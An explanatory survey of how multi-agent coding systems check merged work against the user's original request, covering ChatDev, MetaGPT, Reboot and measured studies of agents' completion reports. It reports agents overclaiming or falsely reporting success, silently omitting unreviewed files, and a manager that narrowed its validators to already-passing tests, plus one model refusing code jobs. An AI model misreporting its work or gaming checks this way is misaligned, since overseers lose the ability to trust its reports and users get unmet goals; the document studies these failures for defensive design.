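# Checking merged agent work against the original goal: reviewers, judges, tests and their measured results

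## What does it mean to check a merged result against the original goal?

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or editing a file, and the program carries it out and returns the result, repeating until the model stops. A multi-agent system runs several agents on one job. In a common arrangement, one agent or program, the orchestrator, divides the job, and other agents, the workers, each carry out one subtask and report back. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a short coding guide, describes a central model that delegates subtasks to worker models and combines their results. The orchestrator also decides when the whole job is finished, and it can get that decision wrong even when every worker has done well.

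The original request is the user's own words, before any agent paraphrases or divides them. The original goal is the outcome the user asked for in those words. Checking a merged result against the original goal means finding out whether the single product the orchestrator assembled does what the user asked. In practice, systems often check something else, such as the separate parts, the workers' reports, or the orchestrator's own plan.

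### From one request to several reports and back

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that organizes its work as a tree, with the user's question at the root. A planner model either sends a task out whole or splits it into at most four child tasks, and it notes which children must wait for another's result. Each task at the bottom of the tree gets its own local orchestrator, which runs up to three workers at a time, reads their reports, sends out more workers if it finds a gap, and writes a summary. When all the children of a task have returned, a model combines their summaries into one for the parent. The user receives the summary at the root as the answer.

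A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. The receiving agent often gets a report about the work, and nearly every report contains a completion claim, which is an agent's statement that its task is done. Deng and colleagues' reports are unusually detailed. A researcher agent lists its finding, its evidence, its confidence, and whether each constraint on the answer is supported, contradicted or unresolved. Even in these reports, "completed" means only that the task's execution has ended. A separate field records whether it found an answer.

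Other designs pass less information upward. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, which documents a feature of the coding agent Claude Code, describes a script that holds the plan and the intermediate results and passes only the final answer to the model that talks to the user. One sample script sends a worker to each file of a web application to look for missing login checks. If a worker stalls on every attempt or hits an unrecoverable error, its result is empty. The last line of the script drops empty results, so the returned list has no entry for that file and no sign that one is missing.

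In software, merging usually means combining edits to text. The version-control program Git combines two sets of edits automatically where it can and reports a conflict where it can't. A merge without conflicts shows that the edits fit together as text, but not that the combined program works.

### A checkout that passes all its tests

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for a checkout where a signed-in customer can apply one discount code, sees the new total, and gets a receipt by email in their own language. The orchestrator splits the request into three subtasks. The discount worker must look up a code, confirm that the customer has signed in, refuse a second code, and return the amount to take off. The total worker must subtract that amount and display the new total. The receipt worker must email a receipt after payment.

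Each worker writes tests and passes them. The discount worker counts in cents, so its test submits a code worth five euros and expects 500. The total worker counts in euros, so its test takes 5 off a basket of 50 and expects 45. The receipt worker's test places an order and finds an email with the amount paid. All three workers report that they are done, the files merge without a conflict, and the orchestrator tells the owner that the checkout is ready.

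Then a French-speaking customer with a 50-euro basket enters the code. The program subtracts 500 euros and shows a total of minus 450. After someone fixes this, the receipt arrives in English. The wrong total comes from an interface fault, which occurs when two parts are built on different assumptions about the form or meaning of what passes between them. The English receipt comes from an unassigned requirement, which is something in the original request that is missing from every worker's assignment.

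The shop is invented, but both faults occur in recorded runs. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,062 annotated runs in which three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) could create workers. When Kimi Code rebuilt a file-handling library, one worker returned file permissions as an integer, while the worker writing the tests expected strings such as "755". The first test run on the combined code produced nine failures, which the orchestrator had to reconcile. In another Kimi Code run, five workers were assigned parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client, but nobody was assigned the core module. The submitted package passed none of the official tests.

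How common this is depends heavily on the setting. Of the 804 coordination failures that Li and colleagues counted, 213 were agents writing to the same files at once, 23 were incomplete briefs, 16 were work without an owner, and only 5 were missing agreements about an interface. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, found interface faults far more often. They mostly studied pairs of agents that serve different developers and have no orchestrator. On tasks where the two halves had to share an interface, 53% of the failures merged cleanly and then broke because the halves didn't match in a name, a function signature or the shape of the data. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, had agents separately redo pairs of already reviewed changes from the history of the web framework Django, and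 found interference in only one of 834 runs. They suggest that development and review had probably already made those changes compatible. When they built tasks on real Django code and designed one change to break something the other relied on, 105 of 108 runs failed.

### Why the parts can pass while the whole fails

An acceptance criterion is a condition, stated before anyone judges the work, that the work must satisfy. Here A1, A2 and A3 are the criteria for the three checkout workers, and G is the original goal. "Every subtask passed" means that A1, A2 and A3 were met. Concluding that G was met also requires assuming that the criteria together cover everything in G, and that each part behaves in the merged program as it did in its own test. Both assumptions fail for the checkout, because no criterion covers the language requirement in G, and the total program received 5 in its test but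 500 from the neighbouring part in the merged program.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that the premise about behaviour is especially fragile for components that are agents. Once embedded, an agent no longer receives the inputs it was tested on. The couplings between agents also emerge only as the system runs, so there is no specification to test them against.

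Better tests of the parts do not fix this. Mediratta and colleagues gave each of two agents the tests that would later grade its own half. On tasks where the two requests change the same code in incompatible ways, the combined program satisfied both requests in 38% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8. A single agent given both requests and all the tests succeeded in 98%. The benchmark includes only tasks where simply merging two correct halves fails, so the 38% does not estimate the success rate on ordinary work. Without any tests, two agents unaware of each other succeeded on 16% of these tasks, while an orchestrator that read both requests and delegated each to a worker succeeded on 58%, close to the 62% for one agent working alone.

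Fuller briefs also help, up to a point. *The Specification Gap* (2026) reports on 51 coding tasks specified at several levels of detail. Even at the most complete level, dividing the work lowered the share of tests passed from 88.6% for a single agent to 58.2% for agents writing separate parts.

### Doing the assignment, and assigning the right thing

People often confuse whether a worker did what the assignment said with whether the assignment, carried out as written, served the original goal. In the checkout, all three workers did what their assignments said. A reviewer who checks the receipt program only against its assignment will be right, by that standard, to approve it, because the orchestrator left the language requirement and the currency unit out of the assignment.

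Li and colleagues report an extreme case in which Kimi Code, asked to rebuild a program that highlights log files, assigned 17 workers to investigate the program's behaviour and none to write the new version. The orchestrator waited for their reports, and the run ended while it was still planning the implementation. The result passed 0 of 785 tests, however good the investigations were.

Vague assignments make the two questions hard to tell apart. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) examined teams of agents that built software from scratch and found that 86% of failed items still earned partial credit. A typical defect was an account-deletion feature that cancelled the user's login token but left the user's messages in place. A worker could in good faith report "add account deletion" as done, but the user who wanted the account gone would disagree.

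### Four places for a check

A check can stand at four points between the worker and the user. Applied to the checkout, they differ as follows.

| Place | What the checker sees | What it compares that with | Cents read as euros | Receipt in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's own check | Its own part and its own test output | The assignment, as the worker understood it | Missed | Missed |
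| A judge at the handoff | One worker's output or report | The assignment, sometimes also the plan or the request | Missed, unless the judge also has the neighbouring part or an agreed unit | Missed, unless the judge also has the request |
| A check on the merged result | The assembled program | Criteria for the whole, often drawn from the plan | Caught by any test that applies a code and reads the total | Missed if the criteria come from the subtasks |
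| A return to the original request (the final check) | The merged result and evidence from running it | The user's own words | Caught if someone runs the checkout | Caught if the checker goes through the request phrase by phrase |

A worker can check its own work with little effort, but it tends to repeat its own misunderstanding when it does. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a blog survey, ranks self-checking lowest unless the check changes the medium, as when an agent writes code and then looks at a screenshot of the page. This is one engineer's ranking, but a sensible one. A screenshot would not have caught the checkout problem, though, because the total worker's page correctly shows 45 when given a 5.

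At the handoff, the checker may be a reviewer (an agent prompted to read and criticise another agent's output), a tester (an agent that runs the output, or writes and runs tests for it) or a model judge (a language model that decides by reading and reasoning whether work meets a criterion). *OrchVis* (2025) uses a more mechanical verifier, which checks hard and soft constraints for each subgoal and reports whether the subgoal is achieved, along with a satisfaction score. If the receipt subgoal has no constraint about language, an English receipt can score full marks. The verifier agents of Deng and colleagues are better able to catch such a gap, since they receive both the original task and the proposed answer and must list every requirement as answered or missing.

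The natural way to check a merged result is with an executable check, a program that runs the work or inspects its effects and returns pass or fail. It can expose faults that a reviewer could not find by reading one part alone. In an example from Xia and colleagues, one worker makes a shop faster by keeping recent prices in memory, and another adds a way to change many prices in the database at once. Both changes are correct, but after the merge, a price drops from 100 to 80 in the database and customers still see 100. An executable check also needs time to run. Li and colleagues report that when Kimi Code divided the rebuilding of a genetics tool among 20 workers, the orchestrator waited for the whole batch until its 40 minutes ran out and never ran its planned final tests. The program compiled but lacked several commands and passed 92 of 440 tests.

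The final check compares the merged result with the user's original request rather than with the plan. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a version of this check in a mode where the user sets a lasting goal. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, so the two cannot differ. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* adds that the agent must compare the objective with concrete evidence, such as test results or generated files, before it marks the goal complete. If the user asks for a response time below 120 milliseconds and the benchmark shows 135, the agent keeps working. Both guides describe intended behaviour and give no error rates. An orchestrator can also do only part of this check. In one run that Li and colleagues describe, it compared the program's normal output and exit codes with the reference, ignored the error messages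 although it knew that they deviated, and declared the task complete.

The missing language requirement could have been found even earlier. Deng and colleagues' system tests each proposed split of a task for coverage before any worker starts. This test covers the plan rather than the result, so it cannot replace the other four checks. They don't measure how much it contributes, because every variant they compare includes it.

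Meiklejohn distinguishes a verifier that gives advice from a gate that work cannot pass without approval. A check's position in the workflow does not determine which of the two it is. If a judge marks the checkout incomplete but the orchestrator may still declare it complete, the judge's verdict is only advice.

### Two ways for a check to be wrong

| | The work meets the goal | The work does not meet the goal |
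|---|---|---|
| **The check passes it** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **The check fails it** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The columns refer to the original goal, even if the checker compared the work with something else. The receipt worker's test therefore counts as a false acceptance, although it is right about the assignment. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) gives a similar case from practice, in which an internal routine passes the agent's own test while the live service that users reach keeps its old behaviour. In 75.3% of the failed runs in that study, the agent had either skipped the relevant check along the user's path or tested a helper or stand-in. The figure covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often successful runs skipped the same check.

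A check can just as easily reject correct work. Suppose a test for the checkout requires the subject line "Your receipt". A correct French email fails it, and a worker may then rewrite the email in English to pass. A correct rejection can also be blamed on the wrong cause. Xia and colleagues at first tested each change alone on only its own tests but tested the merged code on both sets, so they blamed the merge for failures that one change already caused by itself. Nearly all the apparent interference in the Django history disappeared once they ran the same tests throughout and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

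If a check wrongly accepts a merged result, the job ends with the goal unmet. A false rejection leads to more work on a result that was already good, which may damage it. The check's usefulness depends on the rates of both errors and on how much of the work it receives is sound.

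## How often do agents report success that the work does not bear out?

An orchestrator that trusts agents' completion claims accepts bad work whenever a claim is false. The rate of false claims is hard to give as a single number because some researchers measure it as a share of all reports and others as a share of failed runs. Some of the most quoted percentages are only breakdowns of claims already known to be false.

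### False claims in real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents' reports on ordinary work. It used SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents in public code repositories. The researchers started from 1,221 passages that another team had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected it. That left 395 claims. For 56 of these, the logs did not show the actual state of the work. Two authors independently sorted the other 339, comparing each claim with the user's request and the log of the agent's actions.

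Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The others misreported an observation (such as a count), credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Of the 235, Yang and colleagues labelled 110 as overstated completeness, meaning that some required part was missing. In 71, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle, and in 56 it inferred from an edit or a partial check that a feature worked. These figures add up to 237 because a claim can have more than one label.

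In one case of overstated completeness, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project, whose code came from a contributor's own copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But the tests didn't check where the code went, and the agent had pushed it to a new branch in the main repository. The user could see that the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the report. The agent pushed again, which changed nothing, then found the contributor's copy and pushed there.

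The other two kinds are similar to the checkout example. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for its host program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that startup would not hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

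The 69.3% is the share of known false claims that overstated success, not the rate at which agents make false reports. It leaves out every false claim that no user noticed or no agent conceded. It may also be higher than the share among all false claims, since users are likely to notice a broken feature sooner than a wrong explanation of a failure.

Yang and colleagues also give a rate per report, based on a separate random sample of 500 sessions. They took one report from each session where they could, which gave 435 usable reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one. They caution that this rate describes their sample and does not estimate the rate for the whole collection, partly because taking one report per session gives reports unequal chances of selection. The 37% includes reports with any kind of unfaithful claim, even a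 wrong file count, so it is not the rate of false completion claims.

The agent's own logs are often enough to expose a false claim. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives a language model the report, the record of the work, and guidance based on their categories. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was only asked whether it could find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Yang and colleagues note that their labels and the detector may share some errors. This kind of detector also compares the report with the work, not with the original goal, so it can miss work that is reported accurately but doesn't meet the goal. For example, if the receipt worker in the checkout had reported "emails a receipt in English after payment", the report would have been faithful.

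### Overclaiming rates by model

Developers' logs don't allow a fair comparison between models, because the tasks differ from model to model. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models the same five jobs, 20 times each. Each job required reviewing a large set of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or check a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each proprietary model's context window, so the reviews were feasible for those models.

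Smyth and colleagues then compared the agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. For runs that left any file untouched, a model judge classified the report by whether it disclosed the gap, did not mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. The researchers call reports in the last group overclaims, and they count reports in either of the last two groups as misleading.

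| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Explicit overclaim, share of all runs | Misleading, share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25% | 48% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39% | 36% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47% | 39% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18% | 8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22% | 44% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18% | 28% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41% | 34% | 94.9% |
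| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0% | 55% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40% | 31% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40% | 35% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33% | 42% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43% | 42% | 82.5% |
| All models | 1,140 | 32.1% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

Gemini has only 40 runs because it refused the three jobs that involved code. Models can rank quite differently on the last two columns. Grok-4.6 rarely falsely claimed a complete review, but in 54 of its 100 runs it left files out without saying so. When an orchestrator has only the report to go on, an unreported omission is about as harmful as a false claim.

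Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed more (76.8%), but their readers knew that the review was partial.

These rates are probably higher than those in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used large file sets with scattered evidence because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to agent tasks in general. However, the measure is lenient, since an agent that opened only one line of each file and claimed a complete review would not count as overclaiming.

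In a further experiment relevant to orchestrators, the researchers gave six of the models the same five jobs and told them either to hand substantial parts of the review to workers or to do everything themselves, with 600 runs under each instruction. Delegation raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Misleading reports therefore fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, with explicit false claims making up less of that share and silence making up more.

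A user gets a better review from an agent that delegates, but can expect almost no warning when the review is incomplete. One possible reason is that the orchestrator lacks information about which files its workers skipped, though the experiment did not test this. Smyth and colleagues quote documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

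### False success among failed runs

File reviews test whether an agent did the reading it reported, but in customer service it matters more whether an action such as a refund went through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines runs on two benchmarks where a program checks the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent wrote. The paper calls a run a false success when the agent says it completed the task but the check shows that it failed.

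On the first benchmark, tau2-bench, agents handling simulated customer requests failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of those failures, the agent's closing message reported an action that had not taken place. That is 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures with such a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani identified these messages by matching phrases such as "has been cancelled". In a sample of 200 failed runs, half labelled as false success and half as honest admissions of failure, human review matched the labels 91.5% of the time. About a fifth of all failures were too ambiguous to label either way.

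The share also varied with the type of task. False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check the state of things. Advani suggests, only as a hypothesis, that this ability to check may explain the low share, since the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

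On the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments, then write either "success" or "fail" into a status field. Agents had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. Advani also had to exclude two of the four agent designs because they write "success" every time they finish, whatever the outcome, a problem less tied to the age of the models. An orchestrator reading the status field from those designs would learn only that the agent had reached the end of its procedure.

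### A system built on the assumption that workers misreport

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, designed an orchestrator around this problem. Their system, Reboot, translates interpreters (programs that run other programs) from C into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. It first removes the interpreter's features step by step, producing a series of smaller working programs. It then translates the smallest and restores the features one level at a time. At each level, a worker makes repeated attempts and reports one of five statuses after each.

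Wang and colleagues distinguish the status a worker reports from what it actually achieved, which they call reality, and sort faults by how the two relate. A worker may truthfully report that the objective is still unmet, report a wrong status (for instance, by claiming completion while tests fail), repeat the same status without making progress, or crash. The orchestrator sees only the status, so it needs another source of information to tell these faults apart.

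| Status reported | How reality may differ | Reboot's response |
|---|---|---|
| DONE | Tests fail, or a test is missing | Check the work and return the faults to the worker; escalate if it keeps claiming DONE |
| MORE_WORK | The worker is retrying without meaningful change | Compare with earlier attempts; let it continue if there is progress, otherwise suggest another step |
| BLOCKED | The worker could carry on | Suggest a next step; escalate if the worker is going in circles |
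| INFEASIBLE | Another approach exists | Always escalate |
| ERROR | The worker crashed, hung or returned malformed output | Resume or restart it, or escalate |

Two mechanisms supply the missing information. The validity check determines whether the work meets the objective, regardless of what the worker reported. In the history-feedback mechanism, a manager agent does most of the work of comparing the latest status with earlier ones and deciding what to do next.

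When a worker reports DONE, the manager calls a validator agent before accepting the level as finished. The validator runs the tests and looks for cheating, such as hardcoded answers or skipped tests. A reviewer agent then checks code quality, looks for constructs that bypass Rust's safety rules, and double-checks the validator's results. If either agent finds a fault, the manager turns it into a new task for the worker, and the whole check runs again. A rule-based controller rejects out-of-order calls, such as a review before validation. After a set number of rounds without progress, typically five to ten, the manager asks for outside help.

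In the logs of one level, the process worked as intended. A worker was adding regular expressions (a notation for searching text) to a JavaScript interpreter called mujs. Its first attempt passed 122 of 168 tests, and it reported MORE_WORK. The manager saw the count rise to 129, 143 and 150 over the next attempts and let the worker continue. Once all 168 tests passed, the worker reported DONE. The validator confirmed the test result, but the reviewer found 11 compiler warnings, and the manager had the worker fix them before accepting the level. In another program, a worker repeatedly reported DONE although the reviewer kept finding unsafe code, until the manager recognised the loop and called for help.

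Reboot translated six interpreters of roughly 6,000 to 23,000 lines, and all six translations passed every test the system had been given. It raised 125 escalations during the work. Another agent resolved 96, and the other 29 went to a human, who spent about five minutes on each. Wang and colleagues translated each program only once with the full system because of the cost. They also ran no version without the validity check or the history-feedback mechanism, so we can't tell how much either contributed.

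The translations did worse on tests the system had never seen, passing 62% to 92% of them depending on the program. Replacing the worker's opinion with test results made the validity check a large improvement, but a verified DONE still meant only that the supplied tests passed. A user who asked for a working translation of the interpreter would have found features that behaved differently from the original.

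Wang and colleagues also removed the division into feature levels and asked for the largest interpreter in one piece. In the first attempt, the worker called the original C program instead of translating it. Validation caught this, but the manager later gave up on the task. In the second attempt, where the manager could not give up, it told the validator and the reviewer to check only the tests that already passed. The controller had no basis for rejecting the work, because all the required calls were made in the required order. The result passed 50 of the 83 supplied tests. As a safeguard, Reboot then repeated the process with a fresh manager, which did the same thing.

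### What a completion marker tells an orchestrator

The manager in that last run followed the controller's procedure in form only. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish coordination contracts from verification contracts. A coordination contract specifies how an agent must behave towards the orchestrator, for example that it must declare when it has finished, while a verification contract would establish that the output is correct and sufficient. They argue that typical orchestrators implement only coordination contracts, and that problems begin when people or programs treat these as verification.

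Their illustration is a short completion function that returns true under three conditions. The agent's output must contain the word "COMPLETE", no task may still be open, and the declaration must have held over at least two confirmations. The function does not run the code or compare it with a specification. A second function accepts any output that contains the text "tests: pass", which an agent can produce without running the tests. Applied to the checkout, both functions would accept the output of all three workers, even if the total worker had written no program.

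This argument is conceptual. Romanchuk and Bondar wrote the code themselves to illustrate a pattern, and they say their conclusion follows from their assumptions without empirical validation. They don't count how many orchestrators in use work this way, and Reboot shows that an orchestrator can include real verification. They don't consider the coordination contract a defect, because an orchestrator needs to know when a worker has stopped. They say people rely on it too heavily because agents can produce work faster than anyone can examine it. A reviewer with little time per decision turns to the quickest available signal, and reading a "complete" marker is quicker than opening the files.

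*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended. In 60 of those 68, agents could see the evidence but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When an agent made up a fact or a result, the others usually accepted it and passed it on within a few turns.

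A language model did the annotation for that study, which has no figures for how well the model agrees with human annotators. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to save a run. One finding doesn't depend on the annotator, because it came from a plain text search of all 184 logs in one of the collections. In 25 of the 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator with an error, and the surrounding program then printed a line labelled "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had written.

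## What do the reviewer, tester and QA roles in ChatDev and MetaGPT check?

An orchestrator that can't trust a worker's claim that it has finished can have another agent check the work. The practice of giving that agent a job title, such as reviewer, tester or QA (quality assurance) engineer, goes back to two frameworks that imitate a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ran its agents on ChatGPT-3.5, and *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) mainly used GPT-4. Both models are several generations old, so the frameworks' scores are weak evidence about current agents. The designs matter more, because later systems still use versions of the same roles.

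### ChatDev's chain of conversations

ChatDev follows the waterfall model of software development, where a team finishes each phase before starting the next. Its phases are design, coding and testing. During coding, agents write a first version and then complete its unfinished parts. Testing includes code review, in which an agent reads the program without running it, and system testing, in which a tester and a programmer run the program and use the error messages to fix it.

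Each step is a conversation between two agents, an instructor and an assistant. During code review, for example, a reviewer tells a programmer what to fix, and the programmer returns a new version. The programmer may first ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing library. The two continue until they agree on a solution. The next phase receives only that solution, not the conversation that led to it.

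A step ends after two modifications that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds of conversation, even if the reviewer still has an objection. Neither condition shows that the program meets the original goal. The code may stop changing because it is right or because neither agent notices what is wrong.

### How much review and testing added in ChatDev

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on 1,200 software descriptions in areas such as games, education and office work. They considered it impractical to write tests for so many kinds of program, so they used three substitute measures. Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholders where working code should be. Executability is the share that compile and run directly. Consistency is the similarity between the text of the request and the code, measured by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They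 multiplied the three numbers to get an overall quality score.

To find out what each step contributed, they stopped the chain early and scored the programs as they stood.

| Chain stopped after | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 0.4100 | 0.7700 | 0.7958 | 0.2512 |
| Code completion | 0.6250 | 0.7400 | 0.7978 | 0.3690 |
| Code review | 0.5750 | 0.8100 | 0.7980 | 0.3717 |
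| System testing | 0.5600 | 0.8800 | 0.8021 | 0.3953 |

Most of the improvement in quality came from completing the code, before any reviewer or tester saw it. Review then raised the quality score by 0.003 and testing by 0.024. Each step increased the share of programs that ran by seven percentage points, but completeness, the share of programs without placeholders, fell from 62.5% to 56% over the two steps. Qian and colleagues don't explain this fall. The programmer may have resolved some complaints by replacing faulty code with a stub, but nobody has checked. The paper also gives no error margins for these figures, so the gain from review could be noise.

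None of the measures shows that the functions the user requested work. A program can have no placeholders and start without an error but still do the wrong thing. Consistency hardly changed from one step to the next, though it seems closer to the original goal than the other measures. GPT-Engineer, a single-agent tool that Qian and colleagues used for comparison, scored 0.7887 on consistency although only 36% of its programs ran. In the checkout example, code that often mentions discounts, totals and receipts would resemble the owner's request whether it subtracted 5 euros or 500.

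Qian and colleagues list a similar problem as a limitation of their work. When asked for an information management system, the agents may write fixed values into the code instead of connecting to a database. The program can still run without errors and look right on screen. The agents also tended to add features on their own initiative, such as a graphical interface or harder levels in a game. Qian and colleagues consider these additions potentially beneficial, and their measures don't penalise them.

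### What the reviewers and testers complained about

In ChatDev's code review conversations, the most common subject was "Method Not Implemented", which made up 34.85% of the discussions. Qian and colleagues attribute it mostly to unclear requirements and placeholder tags in the code. Reviewers also pointed out missing imports, unused classes, rare exceptions and possible infinite loops.

The most frequent error in system testing was "ModuleNotFound" (45.76%), which means that Python could not find a library or file the program tried to import. Another 30.5% of errors came from undefined names and failed imports.

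An agent can find nearly all of these faults without knowing what the user wanted. An empty method is visible in the code, and the Python interpreter reports a missing module. But the faults in the checkout produce no error message for a tester to work from, because subtracting 500 from 50 is valid arithmetic and a receipt in English is a valid email. ChatDev's reviewers didn't usually raise mismatches between two parts of a program either.

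When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all the agents' prompts, the quality score fell to 0.2212, lower than in any other variant they tried. Without an instruction to look carefully for bugs, the reviewer made general remarks, and the programmer changed little in response. But this variant also removed the programmer's instruction to prefer graphical interfaces, and the programs reverted to plain command-line interfaces. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from the weaker reviewer.

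### MetaGPT's chain of documents

MetaGPT replaces most of the conversation with documents. A Product Manager agent turns the user's request into a requirements document with user stories and a list of requirements. An Architect turns this into a list of files, data structures and interface definitions, and a Project Manager divides the design into tasks. An Engineer writes the code, and a QA Engineer writes tests for it. All the documents go into a shared pool, and each agent subscribes to the kinds its role needs.

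Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the game of telephone, where a message changes as it is passed along. MetaGPT uses fixed document formats to try to prevent this. For the checkout, an interface definition could settle in advance whether amounts are in euros or cents. A requirement that the Product Manager overlooks is harder to recover, because the Architect works mainly from the requirements document.

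The appendix to *MetaGPT* includes an example in which a user asks for a drawing program. (Some of the documents in it describe a tool for reading colours off the screen, so the example seems to combine two runs.) The Engineer's code includes a colour picker with a button that opens a menu of colours. The QA Engineer wrote two tests for the picker. One checks that the picker starts with black, and the other sets the colour to white and checks that the picker then returns white. Neither test presses the button or draws anything. As printed, the test file would not run on its own, because the line that imports the colour picker is commented out.

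These tests are narrow partly because the QA Engineer writes them after receiving the finished code. They are unit tests, which exercise one component at a time. Tests that an agent derives from code tend to confirm that the code does what it appears to do. They can reveal a bug in the colour picker, but not that the user has no way to draw a line.

### Why MetaGPT's designers added execution

Hong and colleagues write that their first versions overlooked errors during review, which they attribute to the model's hallucinations. They added what they call executable feedback, in which the Engineer writes and runs unit tests for its own code. If a test fails, the Engineer compares the error with the requirements document, the design and the existing code, and tries again. This repeats until the test passes or the Engineer has retried three times, so the step can end with code that still fails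 its test.

This check runs the code, but it has the usual weakness of a worker checking its own part. Hong and colleagues still found that adding the feedback loop improved MetaGPT's results on two collections of short programming problems that come with their own tests. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval, to 85.9%, and by 5.4 points on MBPP, to 87.7%. They also had people assess the results on seven larger jobs, such as building a small game.

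| Seven larger jobs | Without execution | With execution |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Manual corrections needed | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Running time in seconds | 503 | 541 |
| Tokens used | 24,613 | 31,255 |

The human rating comes closer to checking the original goal than any of ChatDev's measures, because a person judged whether the program behaved as expected. But it improved by only 0.08, which could easily be chance with seven jobs. The drop in manual corrections is clearer. These mostly fixed wrong imports, class names and file paths, the same type of fault that ChatDev's tester found most often.

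Hong and colleagues did not measure the QA Engineer's contribution to MetaGPT. In an experiment on two tasks, they started with the Engineer alone and added the Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager. The rating rose from 1.0 to 4.0, but no configuration included the QA Engineer. Citing MetaGPT as evidence for a QA role therefore means relying on results for other parts of the system.

The comparisons between the two frameworks are also largely inconclusive, because each team found its own framework to be better and the two used different tasks and measures. In Qian and colleagues' tests, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Hong and colleagues rated MetaGPT at 3.75 and ChatDev at 2.25.

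### How later frameworks changed the roles

*Think-on-Process* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early extension of ChatDev, lets a model choose the phases of work and their order for each job. It divides review into smaller steps, including one in which an agent judges the review comments before any agent acts on them. It also records which sequences of phases succeeded and turns them into advice for later jobs. With GPT-4, this raised the success rate from at most 56% to between 78% and 85%, depending on the type of software, but a program counted as a success if it compiled. Lin and colleagues note that a faulty process can produce code that compiles and a sound one can produce code that doesn't, and they name better feedback than a compiler as future work.

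*ExecuGraph* (2026) describes a later system whose reviewer can comment on code but cannot block it, because a confident but mistaken reviewer had suppressed correct code during development. The system now runs the code and judges it by the result. It uses fixed tests for problems in a prepared collection. For anything else, a model writes the tests and the expected answers, so the decision still depends on how well a model interpreted the task.

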